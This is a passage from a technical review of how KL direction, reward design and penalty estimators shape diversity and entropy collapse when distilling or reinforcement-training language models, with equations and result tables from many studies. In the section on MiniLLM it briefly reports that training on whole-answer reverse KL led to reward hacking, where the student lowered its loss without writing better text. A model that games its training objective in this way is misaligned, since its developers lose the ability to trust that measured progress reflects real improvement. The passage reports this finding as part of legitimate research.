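The argument needs only a softmax layer whose logits training can scale up or down together. At an optimum, a small rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, which implies that the average logit is the same whether one draws tokens from the student or from the teacher. The student's average log-probability is then the same for both kinds of token too. For its own tokens this average is minus its entropy, and for the teacher's tokens it is minus the cross-entropy, which equals H(teacher) plus the remaining forward KL. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher, by exactly the amount of the mismatch. (The thank-you policy has one parameter and cannot rescale its logits, so the equation does not hold for it, but its entropy does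 rise from the target's 0.83 to 1.04 under forward KL. Under reverse KL it falls to 0.36.)

Ordinary pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise forward KL with the training text as the teacher, so the equation predicts that a model's entropy on that text equals its loss. The two matched closely for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. This helps explain the Olmo 3 results of Karouzos and colleagues, in which most of the diversity disappeared during supervised fine-tuning even though the loss was mass-covering. Forward KL raises a model's entropy only relative to the teacher's, and fine-tuning data already has low entropy.

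Reverse KL has no such equation. One can write it as

KL(student‖teacher) = −Σ student(y) · log teacher(y) − H(student).

Minimising the first term concentrates the student on what the teacher rates most likely, while minimising the second spreads it out. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect of changing the balance in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*. With weight λ on the first term and 1 − λ on the second, the best unrestricted student is the teacher's distribution raised to the power λ/(1−λ) and rescaled. For a teacher at (0.8, 0.2), λ = 2/3 gives about (0.94, 0.06) and λ = 1/3 gives about (0.67, 0.33). Plain reverse KL weights the terms equally, so the best unrestricted student matches the teacher, and the tendency to narrow comes from the student's limits rather than from the formula alone.

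In the toy model, reverse KL lowered entropy below the teacher's over a wide range of settings. But when Zucchet and Linderman made the teacher very diffuse or added too many contexts, entropy rose above the teacher's. A nearly flat teacher rates all tokens about the same, so the first term barely distinguishes between them and the second dominates. In the limit of an almost uniform teacher, forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen-Shannon family all have the same solution. The student keeps only the part of the teacher's preferences that it can represent and is otherwise uniform. With the toy model's default 128 dimensions and 2,048 contexts, the formula for this limit implies that the student's entropy rises by about 94% of the gap between the teacher's entropy and the maximum possible.

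The same reversal occurs in the thank-you example if the target gives the bad blends 12% instead of 4%, and each good phrase 44%. Reverse KL is then lowest at t = 0.5, where forward KL is also lowest. At that point the policy writes blends half the time and has an entropy of 1.04, slightly above the target's 0.98.

Gu and colleagues recommend reverse KL for open-ended tasks because it should keep a small student on the teacher's most likely text. But if the teacher spreads its probability very widely, reverse KL may lose that property and let the student drift onto bad tokens, as forward KL does. Whether this happens depends on how diffuse the teacher is at each token, and even a prompt with thousands of acceptable answers need not keep the teacher diffuse for long. A riddle can open in many ways, but after a few words the rest is often fairly predictable. Aligned teachers also have much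 narrower distributions than base models, as Yang found by measuring branching factors. Zucchet and Linderman saw no average rise in entropy from reverse KL in any of their language-model runs, though these covered mathematics and chemistry. They still expect a rise in some individual contexts.

The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence has a weight that moves it from forward KL to reverse KL. Early in training, the toy student's entropy fell gradually as the weight moved towards reverse KL, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at some point along the way. A weight that gives a middle level of entropy in a short run may therefore give nearly the highest or lowest level in a long one.

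### Whole answers and single tokens

So far "the divergence" could mean a comparison of whole answers or of next-token probabilities, which are related by a chain rule. The reverse KL between distributions over whole answers equals the sum, over positions, of the next-token reverse KL, averaged over text that the student has written up to that point. The same holds for forward KL, but with text written by the teacher. Minimizing whole-answer reverse KL therefore leads to on-policy distillation, while minimizing whole-answer forward KL leads to training on the teacher's text.

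At the token level, these pairings are optional. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) sets out all four combinations of KL direction and text source. For example, a student can train on its own text with next-token forward KL, which would correct it strongly for giving "Vielen" too little probability as a first word, even if it never writes that word.

Whole-answer and token-level reverse KL can have the same value and still train the student differently. In on-policy training, each word the student chooses changes the text it must continue, and therefore its later losses. Most implementations ignore this effect when they compute the gradient. Suppose the teacher gives "Danke" and "Vielen" a probability of 0.5 each as the first word, and the student continues "Danke" perfectly but "Vielen" badly, with a later reverse KL of 2. Minimising whole-answer reverse KL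 would cut the student's probability of "Vielen" to about 12%, because the best probability for each first word is proportional to the teacher's probability times exp(−later reverse KL). The usual token-level training compares only the first-word probabilities at this step, so it leaves "Vielen" at 50%.

The capacity argument for reverse KL relies on the student avoiding openings that it can't finish well. Gu and colleagues' *MiniLLM* is among the few papers that send gradients through the sampling, and Zucchet and Linderman name it as an exception. The part of the gradient that others leave out is noisy and takes a lot of compute to estimate, and training on whole-answer reverse KL alone led to reward hacking, in which the student lowers the loss without writing better text. But without that part, *MiniLLM*'s case for reverse KL doesn't automatically carry over to the simpler on-policy distillation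 that many developers now use.

To save memory, many implementations take another shortcut and compare only the k most likely tokens, which can hide missing answers completely. If those are the student's top k tokens and the code rescales both distributions to sum to 1 over them, a good token outside that list produces no gradient, even under forward KL.

### Separating the divergence from the training text

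Developers usually pair reverse KL with on-policy text, so either one could be responsible for the low diversity of students trained this way. To separate the two effects, Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems, using each KL direction with text from either the teacher or the student. For every teacher and both kinds of text, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. On-policy text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. Each configuration ran only once, but Zhao and colleagues had found the same ordering with a similar set-up: entropy depended mainly on the KL direction and much less on which model generated the text.

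The effect on accuracy is less clear. With answers sampled at temperature 1, Zucchet and Linderman's forward-KL students looked worse than the untrained student, and their reverse-KL students looked slightly better. At temperature 0.6, all twelve trained students scored higher than the untrained one, with 43.0% to 46.3% on the MATH500 problems against its 42.9%. Much of the apparent advantage of reverse KL may therefore come from sharper sampling, which lowering the temperature also produces. Agarwal and colleagues had found the same thing with summaries.

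Zhao and colleagues did find that reverse KL gave higher average accuracy at temperature 0.6, by 2.45 points across all their comparisons, but the gain came with drawbacks. The results below compare the two students on MATH500 in long training on the student's own text with the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

| | Average accuracy | Pass@3 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
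| Reverse KL | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |

The length limit was 8,192 tokens, so the reverse-KL student almost always kept generating until it reached the limit. When Zhao and colleagues continued training both students with reinforcement learning, the reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to 36%, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples, and the reverse-KL student's samples had little variety left.

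Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found a different result on accuracy. They distilled Llama 8B teachers into a 1B student on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Forward KL averaged 71% to 73% with every text source and learning rate they tried, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On an arithmetic puzzle where both KL directions had similar pass@1, forward KL had clearly higher pass@10. They attribute reverse KL's instability to the gradients above. The forward gradient for a token always lies between −1 and 1, while the reverse gradient is unbounded when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none.

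Other comparisons do not settle the matter. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), which trains on only the opening part of each answer, got its best results from reverse KL on the student's own text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), forward KL did better, with a cross-entropy of 2.42 against 2.70, but cross-entropy is close to what forward KL minimises, which gave it an advantage. Learning rates also differed widely between studies. Zhao and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, while Piskorz and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and found that their reverse-KL students were very sensitive to this setting. The choice of divergence had a consistent effect on entropy in the studies that measured it, but its effect on accuracy varied.

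In one of Piskorz and colleagues' tests, a mode-seeking student mostly stayed in the mode where it started, even though the teacher would have used another. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish and gave the student no such instruction. When trained with reverse KL on its own text, the student mostly kept reasoning in English. In the other three combinations, it switched to Spanish almost completely. Their explanation is that once an answer is half-written in English, English continuations are still likely under the teacher, so the student could keep reverse KL low without covering the Spanish ones.

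The narrowing is most dangerous when it compounds. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given extra information, such as a correct solution. This information makes the teacher's predictions more certain, the student learns to match them, and the next teacher inherits that certainty. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct this way on chemistry questions. Its entropy collapsed under reverse KL but stayed stable under an evenly weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence. Among the settings they tried that avoided collapse, accuracy differed by only a few points. In a second set of runs, they trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics. Reverse KL at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ left the student worse than before training, while divergences closer to forward KL still improved it at three times that rate.

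## How reward, reference model and penalty set the target

In distillation the target is the teacher, but in reinforcement learning it follows from the reward, reference model and penalty that developers choose, and they seldom write it down. The rule of thumb applies to the policy's distance from this target, but the divergence developers set in their code is usually the penalty, which measures the policy's distance from the reference model.

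### Two divergences in one objective

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, and that a reverse KL penalty changes the optimum. Writing the penalty out gives

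expected reward − β · KL(policy‖reference)
= Σ policy(y) · [reward(y) − β log policy(y) + β log reference(y)]
= −β · Σ policy(y) · log[ policy(y) / (reference(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)) ].

The product reference(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a distribution, the target, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(policy‖target).

The normalising constant Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target, even if the policy can never reach the target. The penalty is also a reverse KL divergence, but it is measured against the reference model, so it is zero at the start of training, when the policy equals that model. The divergence from the target falls to zero only if training succeeds completely.

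Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and the target as the posterior. Choosing the target is then a separate problem from approximating it, so training can go wrong because the target poorly describes what developers want or because the policy poorly approximates the target.

### How narrow the target is

For any two answers A and B, Z cancels, which leaves

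log[target(A)/target(B)] = log[reference(A)/reference(B)] + (reward(A) − reward(B))/β.

GX-Chen and colleagues use this equation to show how narrow ordinary targets are. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the reference model and A scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the target makes A e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as B. Reward models can produce much larger gaps between answers of similar quality, such as the 0.85 between the map and footsteps riddles in Jain and colleagues' study. Even at β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds in favour of the map riddle by nearly 5,000.

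With verifiable rewards, all correct answers score 1, so the reward term cancels when we compare two of them. The ratio of their probabilities is therefore the same in the target as in the reference model. If the reference model produces one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the target. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between correct ones.

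When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer comes out ahead. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, answer A has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and answer B has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. B is better but rarer. The two are equally likely in the target when

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132.

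| β | More likely answer in the target | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 4.1 |
| 0.15 | A | 1.3 |
| 0.132 | Neither | 1 |
| 0.10 | B | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | B | about 10 billion |

The probabilities of the two answers stay within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21. A prompt with thousands of acceptable answers has thousands of such pairs, each balanced at its own value of β, so in general no single β can balance them all.

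### Why a forward penalty does not fix it

Someone who wants variety might switch to a forward penalty, KL(reference‖policy), because forward KL is mass-covering. This changes the target to a different family. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective, so reward(y) + β · reference(y)/policy(y) must equal the same number, Λ, for every answer. Solving for the policy gives

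target(y) = β · reference(y) / (Λ − reward(y)),

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

This target is less sensitive to reward gaps. If a prompt has only two answers, equally likely under the reference model and with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, then at β = 0.001 the better one is 200 times as likely, compared with 10⁴³ times under the reverse penalty. It still gets 99.5% of the probability. When answers have equal rewards, the forward penalty also preserves their probability ratio under the reference model. For the earlier model, which gives two valid proofs probabilities of 6% and 2%, both penalties' targets keep the 3 to 1 ratio at β = 0.1. Invalid proofs make up 0.05% of the target under the reverse penalty and 9.1% under the forward penalty.

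Training with a forward penalty is not equivalent to minimising forward KL either. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the forward-penalty objective is not the gradient of a forward KL for any fixed distribution. The previous section's findings on forward KL in distillation therefore do not carry over to forward penalties. Developers come closer to minimising forward KL when they filter a model's answers and fine-tune on the good ones.

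GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the conference version of the paper, that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. Using a different analysis, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) similarly argues that none of the reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties prevents a model from settling on one strategy, with forward KL and Jensen-Shannon failing when rewards are large.

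### Changing the reward instead

If the reward and the reference model make the target narrow, changing the reward can widen it. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adds a few lines to an ordinary training step:

1. Sample a batch of answers from the policy and compute each answer's reward and its probability under the reference model.
2. Among the answers whose reward reaches a threshold τ, pick the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, z.
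3. For every answer y that reaches the threshold, replace its reward with reward(z) + β · [log reference(z) − log reference(y)].
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged.
5. Update the policy as usual, with the new rewards and the same penalty.

The new reward works because it cancels the factor reference(y) in the formula for the reverse-penalty target. Every answer above the threshold then gets the same probability, proportional to reference(z) · exp(reward(z)/β). For the two proofs at β = 0.1, the common one keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1 + 0.1 · log 3, or about 1.11. That small bonus is enough to change the target ratio between them from 3-to-1 to 1-to-1.

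MARA also erases reward differences above the threshold. In the example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, a threshold of 0.7 would make the worse answer the anchor because it is more common. At β = 0.1, the better answer's reward would then fall from 1.0 to 0.94. The threshold therefore defines which answers are acceptable. It is easy to set for verifiable rewards. For reward models, GX-Chen and colleagues use an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, so some answers always pass, however poor the batch.

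The target spreads probability evenly over strings, which again raises the problem of deciding which answers count as different. A riddle with a hundred acceptable wordings would get a hundred times the probability of a riddle with one. Above the threshold, the reference model also no longer lowers the probability of odd text, so a garbled answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly is as likely in the target as a fluent one. A drug design test, where a model writes molecules as strings, shows the difference between counting strings and counting kinds. At the lower of two reward thresholds, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569) but fewer structurally dissimilar ones (59 against 67, with standard deviations of 8 and 3).

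In their simplest language-model test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They used several penalty strengths and random seeds. With ordinary rewards, the model collapsed to a single number in all but one run, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, the model produced the two numbers about equally often in many runs and still learned the format. Both penalty directions gave this result.

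For open-ended requests, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, using a reward model to score the responses. They then sampled ten answers to each NoveltyBench prompt and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Model | Reward on new prompts | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers out of 10 |
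|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 0.413 ± 0.015 | 0.220 ± 0.009 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 0.497 ± 0.014 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 0.514 ± 0.014 | 0.192 ± 0.008 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.186 ± 0.008 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 0.568 ± 0.012 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

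MARA with a forward penalty looks best, but it leads RLOO in distinct answers by only about two standard errors, and MARA with a reverse penalty is within one standard error of the untrained model. Semantic diversity, measured with embeddings, fell in every trained model, and MARA did not reduce that decline. GRPO and RLOO barely changed the number of distinct answers, so there was also little collapse to correct.

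### Is the target at fault, or the way there?

Kruszewski and colleagues accept the same formula for the target but draw the opposite conclusion. With a reward of 0 or 1, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the original model without its wrong answers, as β falls towards zero. They consider this filtered model ideal, and attribute the loss of diversity to using the reverse KL to train a policy with limited capacity towards the target.

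Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A target with two correct answers in a ratio of 15 to 1 fails this test, and its effective number of answers is about 1.3. For Kruszewski and colleagues, the same target has lost no diversity, because the original model's correct answers had the same ratio. The dispute covers only rewards of 0 or 1. The case for the filtered model does not justify the target that a reward model with many different scores produces, where small gaps in reward can wipe out good answers.

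With verifiable rewards, trained models sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model when both get many attempts. This common observation supports Kruszewski and colleagues, because a narrow target cannot explain it. Removing wrong answers raises the probability of every correct one, so the target's pass@k is never lower than the original model's. A policy that scores below the original model on its training problems therefore does not match its target.

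Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains how limited capacity could cause the departure. Take five possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which only the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the policy cannot represent this and has to choose between two alternatives:

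- a broad policy that keeps the three correct answers in proportion but is wrong 7% of the time
- a narrow policy that gives 0.88 to the third answer, 0.05 to each of the other correct ones and is wrong 2% of the time.

The narrow policy earns 0.05 more reward, but its KL from the reference model is 1.22, compared with 0.44 for the broad one. Its total score is therefore higher when 0.05 exceeds 0.78β, or when β is below about 0.064. A policy that could represent the filtered model would score higher than both at low β. If the policy can't represent that model, a weaker penalty pushes it towards a smaller set of correct answers, even though the target does not narrow.

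Dymetman also shows that β can be restated as the share of correct answers in the target. For a model that starts out 8% correct, β = 0.14 gives a target that is 99% correct. Lowering β to 0.001 makes the penalty 140 times weaker but adds at most one percentage point to that share. If coverage keeps falling over that range, the change in the target is too small to be the cause.

Training also cannot directly minimize reverse KL to the filtered model, because it is infinite for any policy that gives wrong answers some probability, as every ordinary language model does. Forward KL to the filtered model is finite, and so are the alpha-divergences between forward and reverse KL, which Kruszewski and colleagues use to train theorem provers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also identifies reverse KL as the problem and trains with an approximation to forward KL.

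### Collapse without a narrow target or limited capacity

Diversity can also disappear because of how policies learn from their own samples. When developers drop the KL penalty, as many now do for verifiable rewards, every policy that is always correct gets the same score, however many different answers it gives. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO still soon comes to favor some correct answers over others, because it samples common answers more often and so reinforces them more, which makes them even more common. An answer with a probability well below 1/K, where K is the number of samples per prompt, usually goes unsampled and loses probability to the others. In a small simulation with three equally likely correct answers, chance differences in the samples were enough to make GRPO converge on one.

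Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same feedback operates without any sampling noise. They give each outcome its own logit and follow the exact gradient of expected reward. The log-ratio of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ,

where p is the outcome's probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the more common one pulls ahead for as long as some wrong answers remain. For the model that produces two valid proofs 6% and 2% of the time, solving these equations gives a ratio of about 20 to 1 by the time the policy is 90% correct, and about 65 to 1 at 99%. The filtered model keeps it at 3 to 1.

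This collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable whatever the algorithm. An update that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(step size × reward) and then rescales would keep the ratio at 3 to 1. Any KL penalty makes 3 to 1 the optimum again, although a weak one may act too slowly to matter. Long runs may add another problem, since *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes entropy collapse to the target itself gradually degrading as variance accumulates.

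Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each sample's reward by the fraction of samples in the current group that reach the same outcome. If 12 of 16 samples reach correct answer A and 4 reach correct answer B, each A receives 1/0.75, about 1.33, and each B receives 1/0.25 = 4. Both answers then receive a total of 16. In the idealised model, training stops changing the probabilities when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally good outcomes become equally likely, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model.

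That final distribution suits rewards of 0 or 1 better than graded ones. If a prompt has one excellent answer with a reward of 1 and a thousand mediocre ones with rewards of 0.5 each, the excellent answer gets 0.2% of the probability. The method also needs a way to tell when two samples have reached the same outcome, which is easy when the answers are numbers but hard when they are stories.

Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each trained language model found.

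| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, though the 43.9% for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, without a clear trend. In a separate grid world, two equally rewarded goals had 35 and 7 paths leading to them. Ordinary GRPO ended up going almost entirely to the goal with more paths. The scaled version kept visiting both, but used only a few of the paths to each. A similar model in mathematics would give every correct result but use only one method for each.

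### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different assumptions and call for different remedies.

| Cause of the collapse | Capacity of the policy | Training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow target (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Enough to represent the target | Gets close to the target | Change the reward |
| Reverse KL to a broad target (Kruszewski and colleagues, Dymetman) | Too little to represent the target | Finds the best policy available | Change the divergence |
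| Feedback from the policy's own samples (Lochab and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues) | Can be unlimited | Reinforces common answers more than rare ones | Reward rare correct answers more |

The existing experiments do not cleanly separate the effect of a narrow target from the effect of feedback during training. MARA's success on the "1 or 2" task fits the narrow-target explanation, but giving a rare correct answer a higher reward also counteracts the feedback. With equal rewards, the target should also keep the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. If a run becomes more lopsided than that, it has overshot the target, and if it settles on 2, it has moved in the opposite direction. FlowRL's results suggest that a good target is not enough. FlowRL uses reverse KL to approach a target that gives equally rewarded outcomes equal probability, at least when no reference model favours one of them.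 Sinha and colleagues found that, on a grid with four equally good peaks, it collapsed onto one.

To distinguish the effect of limited capacity from that of the course of training, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a divergence close to forward KL and moving gradually towards reverse KL. If the final policy is more diverse than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the course of training matters, but if the two policies are alike, the outcome depends on which policies the model can represent.

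A more direct test is possible when the original model is right often enough for developers to sample the filtered target by discarding wrong answers. They could first fine-tune the policy on these samples, which minimises forward KL. If the policy cannot reproduce the right proportions, capacity is the limit. If it can, they could continue training it with ordinary penalised reinforcement learning. If the policy then narrows, feedback or noise in training must be responsible, because the policy has enough capacity and started close to the target. If it stays close to the target and is still not varied enough for users, the target is the problem.

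### When the code applies a different penalty

All of this assumes that the code applies the penalty in the formula, which is often not the case. Developers cannot sum over every possible answer, so they estimate the reverse KL penalty from the tokens that the policy samples. With r = reference(token)/policy(token), the two usual estimators are

- K1 = −log r
- K3 = r − 1 − log r.

Both estimates are correct on average, but training uses the gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient depends on whether developers subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

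| Estimator and place | Average effect when the policy trains on its own fresh samples | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended reverse penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | The reverse penalty plus an error | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | A forward penalty on each token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds only noise to the gradient, because K1's gradient is that of the sampled token's log-probability, which averages to zero. For example, if a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient for the first token's logit is 0.1 in 90% of samples and −0.9 in the other 10%.

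GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. The gradient of K3 weights each sampled token by r, which turns an average over the policy's tokens into an average over the reference model's tokens. This gives the gradient of KL(reference‖policy) at each position, on text that the policy wrote. Developers who believe they are using GRPO with a reverse penalty may therefore be using a token-level forward penalty, and an experiment meant to compare the two directions may be comparing two versions of the same direction.

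Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, and both models did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and Llama's was 16% and 4%. They measured accuracy rather than diversity, so the estimator's effect on the range of answers remains open.

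Large training runs add another source of error because they often train on text generated by a slightly older copy of the policy. When they do, none of the four set-ups gives the exact gradient of the intended penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reweight the samples to correct this error for each direction of KL.

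## Preference training with an adjustable divergence

In preference training, one can adjust either the divergence that measures the distance between the policy and the target or the one that penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Five methods published between 2023 and 2025 each make one of these divergences adjustable.

| Method | What it compares | What the trainer chooses |
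|---|---|---|
| f-DPG | The policy with a target written down in advance | The divergence |
| f-PO | The policy with the optimal policy that the preferences imply | The divergence |
| f-DPO | The policy with the reference model | The divergence used as a penalty |
| Soft Preference Learning | The policy with the reference model | A higher weight on entropy within the reverse penalty |
| H-DPO | The policy with the reference model | A lower weight on entropy within the reverse penalty |

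### Fitting a stated target

Go and colleagues introduced f-DPG in 2023. The developer first specifies a target distribution. This can be the usual RLHF target, the original model's distribution with every text that fails a test removed, or a distribution with fixed proportions, such as one where female pronouns outnumber male ones in half of the biographies.

Training then minimises a chosen f-divergence between the policy and this target. As in reinforcement learning, it samples texts from the policy and raises or lowers their probabilities, but it uses −f'(policy(y)/target(y)) in place of the reward. The table gives this pseudo-reward in terms of r = target(y)/policy(y). Every entry except total variation is shifted by a constant to be zero at r = 1, which leaves the average gradient unchanged.

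| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Neglected text, r = 50 | Overused text, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | r − 1 | 49 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | log r | 3.9 | −4.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ log((1 + r)/2) | 1.6 | −0.34 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if r > 1, −0.5 if r < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL strongly rewards text to which the policy assigns too little probability, but the policy rarely samples such text. The gradient therefore depends on a few samples with very large rewards, which makes it noisy. Reverse KL mainly lowers the probability of text that the policy produces too often.

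Go and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks, mostly with a GPT-2 model of 117 million parameters. When the target favoured positive sentiment, reverse KL gave the most positive text and the lowest entropy. Training with reverse KL did not reduce the other three divergences, while training with any of the others reduced all four. In another test, the model had to include a given word. The words ranged from "amazing", which originally appeared in one of the model's texts in 1,000, to "Wikileaks", which appeared in one in 125,000. Forward KL did worst in this test, even when success was measured by forward KL. Reverse KL again lowered entropy, but the generated sentences were not significantly less diverse.

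Jensen-Shannon divergence balanced alignment and diversity well on every task where they plotted the trade-off, so they recommended it as a default. The differences between divergences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also tested a policy that had the same architecture as the target and could match it. Reverse KL narrowed the policy at first, but it later spread to cover the rest of the target. This agrees with the later theory that the direction of KL matters when capacity or training time is limited. Forward KL still lagged, so noisy gradients can cancel its theoretical advantage in coverage.

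### Changing the penalty

f-DPO, which Wang and colleagues also introduced in 2023, needs no explicit target and no sampling during training. Like DPO, it assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(reward(A) − reward(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With t = policy/reference for each answer, the reverse penalty implies

reward(y) = β log t(y) + β log Z.

The constant Z cancels when one subtracts the two rewards, which leaves the DPO loss for a pair in which people preferred A:

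−log σ(β log t(A) − β log t(B)).

f-DPO replaces the logarithm with the derivative of the chosen generator:

−log σ(β f'(t(A)) − β f'(t(B))).

The objective is expected reward minus β times the f-divergence from the reference model. At the best policy, reward(y) = β f'(t(y)) + λ − a(y). λ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels as Z did. The term a(y) comes from the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative, and it can be positive only for answers to which the best policy gives zero probability. It differs between answers, so it would not cancel.

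Wang and colleagues' condition removes a(y): f' must be invertible and undefined at zero, and the reference model must give every answer some probability. For the divergences they use, f' falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so the best policy never drops an answer. The derivatives are:

- reverse KL: log t + 1 (the 1 cancels)
- forward KL: −1/t
- alpha-divergence: (1 − t^(α−1))/(1 − α)
- Jensen-Shannon: ½ log(2t/(1 + t)).

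The chi-squared divergence fails the condition because its derivative, 2(t − 1), is finite at zero. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a policy trained with a chi-squared penalty gives the worse one zero probability once the reward gap reaches 4β. Any larger gap gives the same policy, so the policy does not determine the rewards. Total variation fails because its derivative takes only two values.

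The derivatives also affect how training changes the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Under the reverse penalty, making A ten times as likely widens the margin by 2.3β, and so does making B ten times less likely. Under the forward penalty, making A ten times as likely adds only 0.9β, while making B ten times less likely adds 9β. Training can therefore reduce the forward-penalty loss much more easily by lowering the probability of the rejected answer than by raising that of the preferred one.

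The main experiment trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and sampled 25 answers per prompt. Accuracy is the share of comparison pairs that the model ranks correctly, so random guessing would give 50%. Self-BLEU measures shared wording between answers, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. As before, α = 0 is forward KL and α = 1 is reverse KL.

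| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

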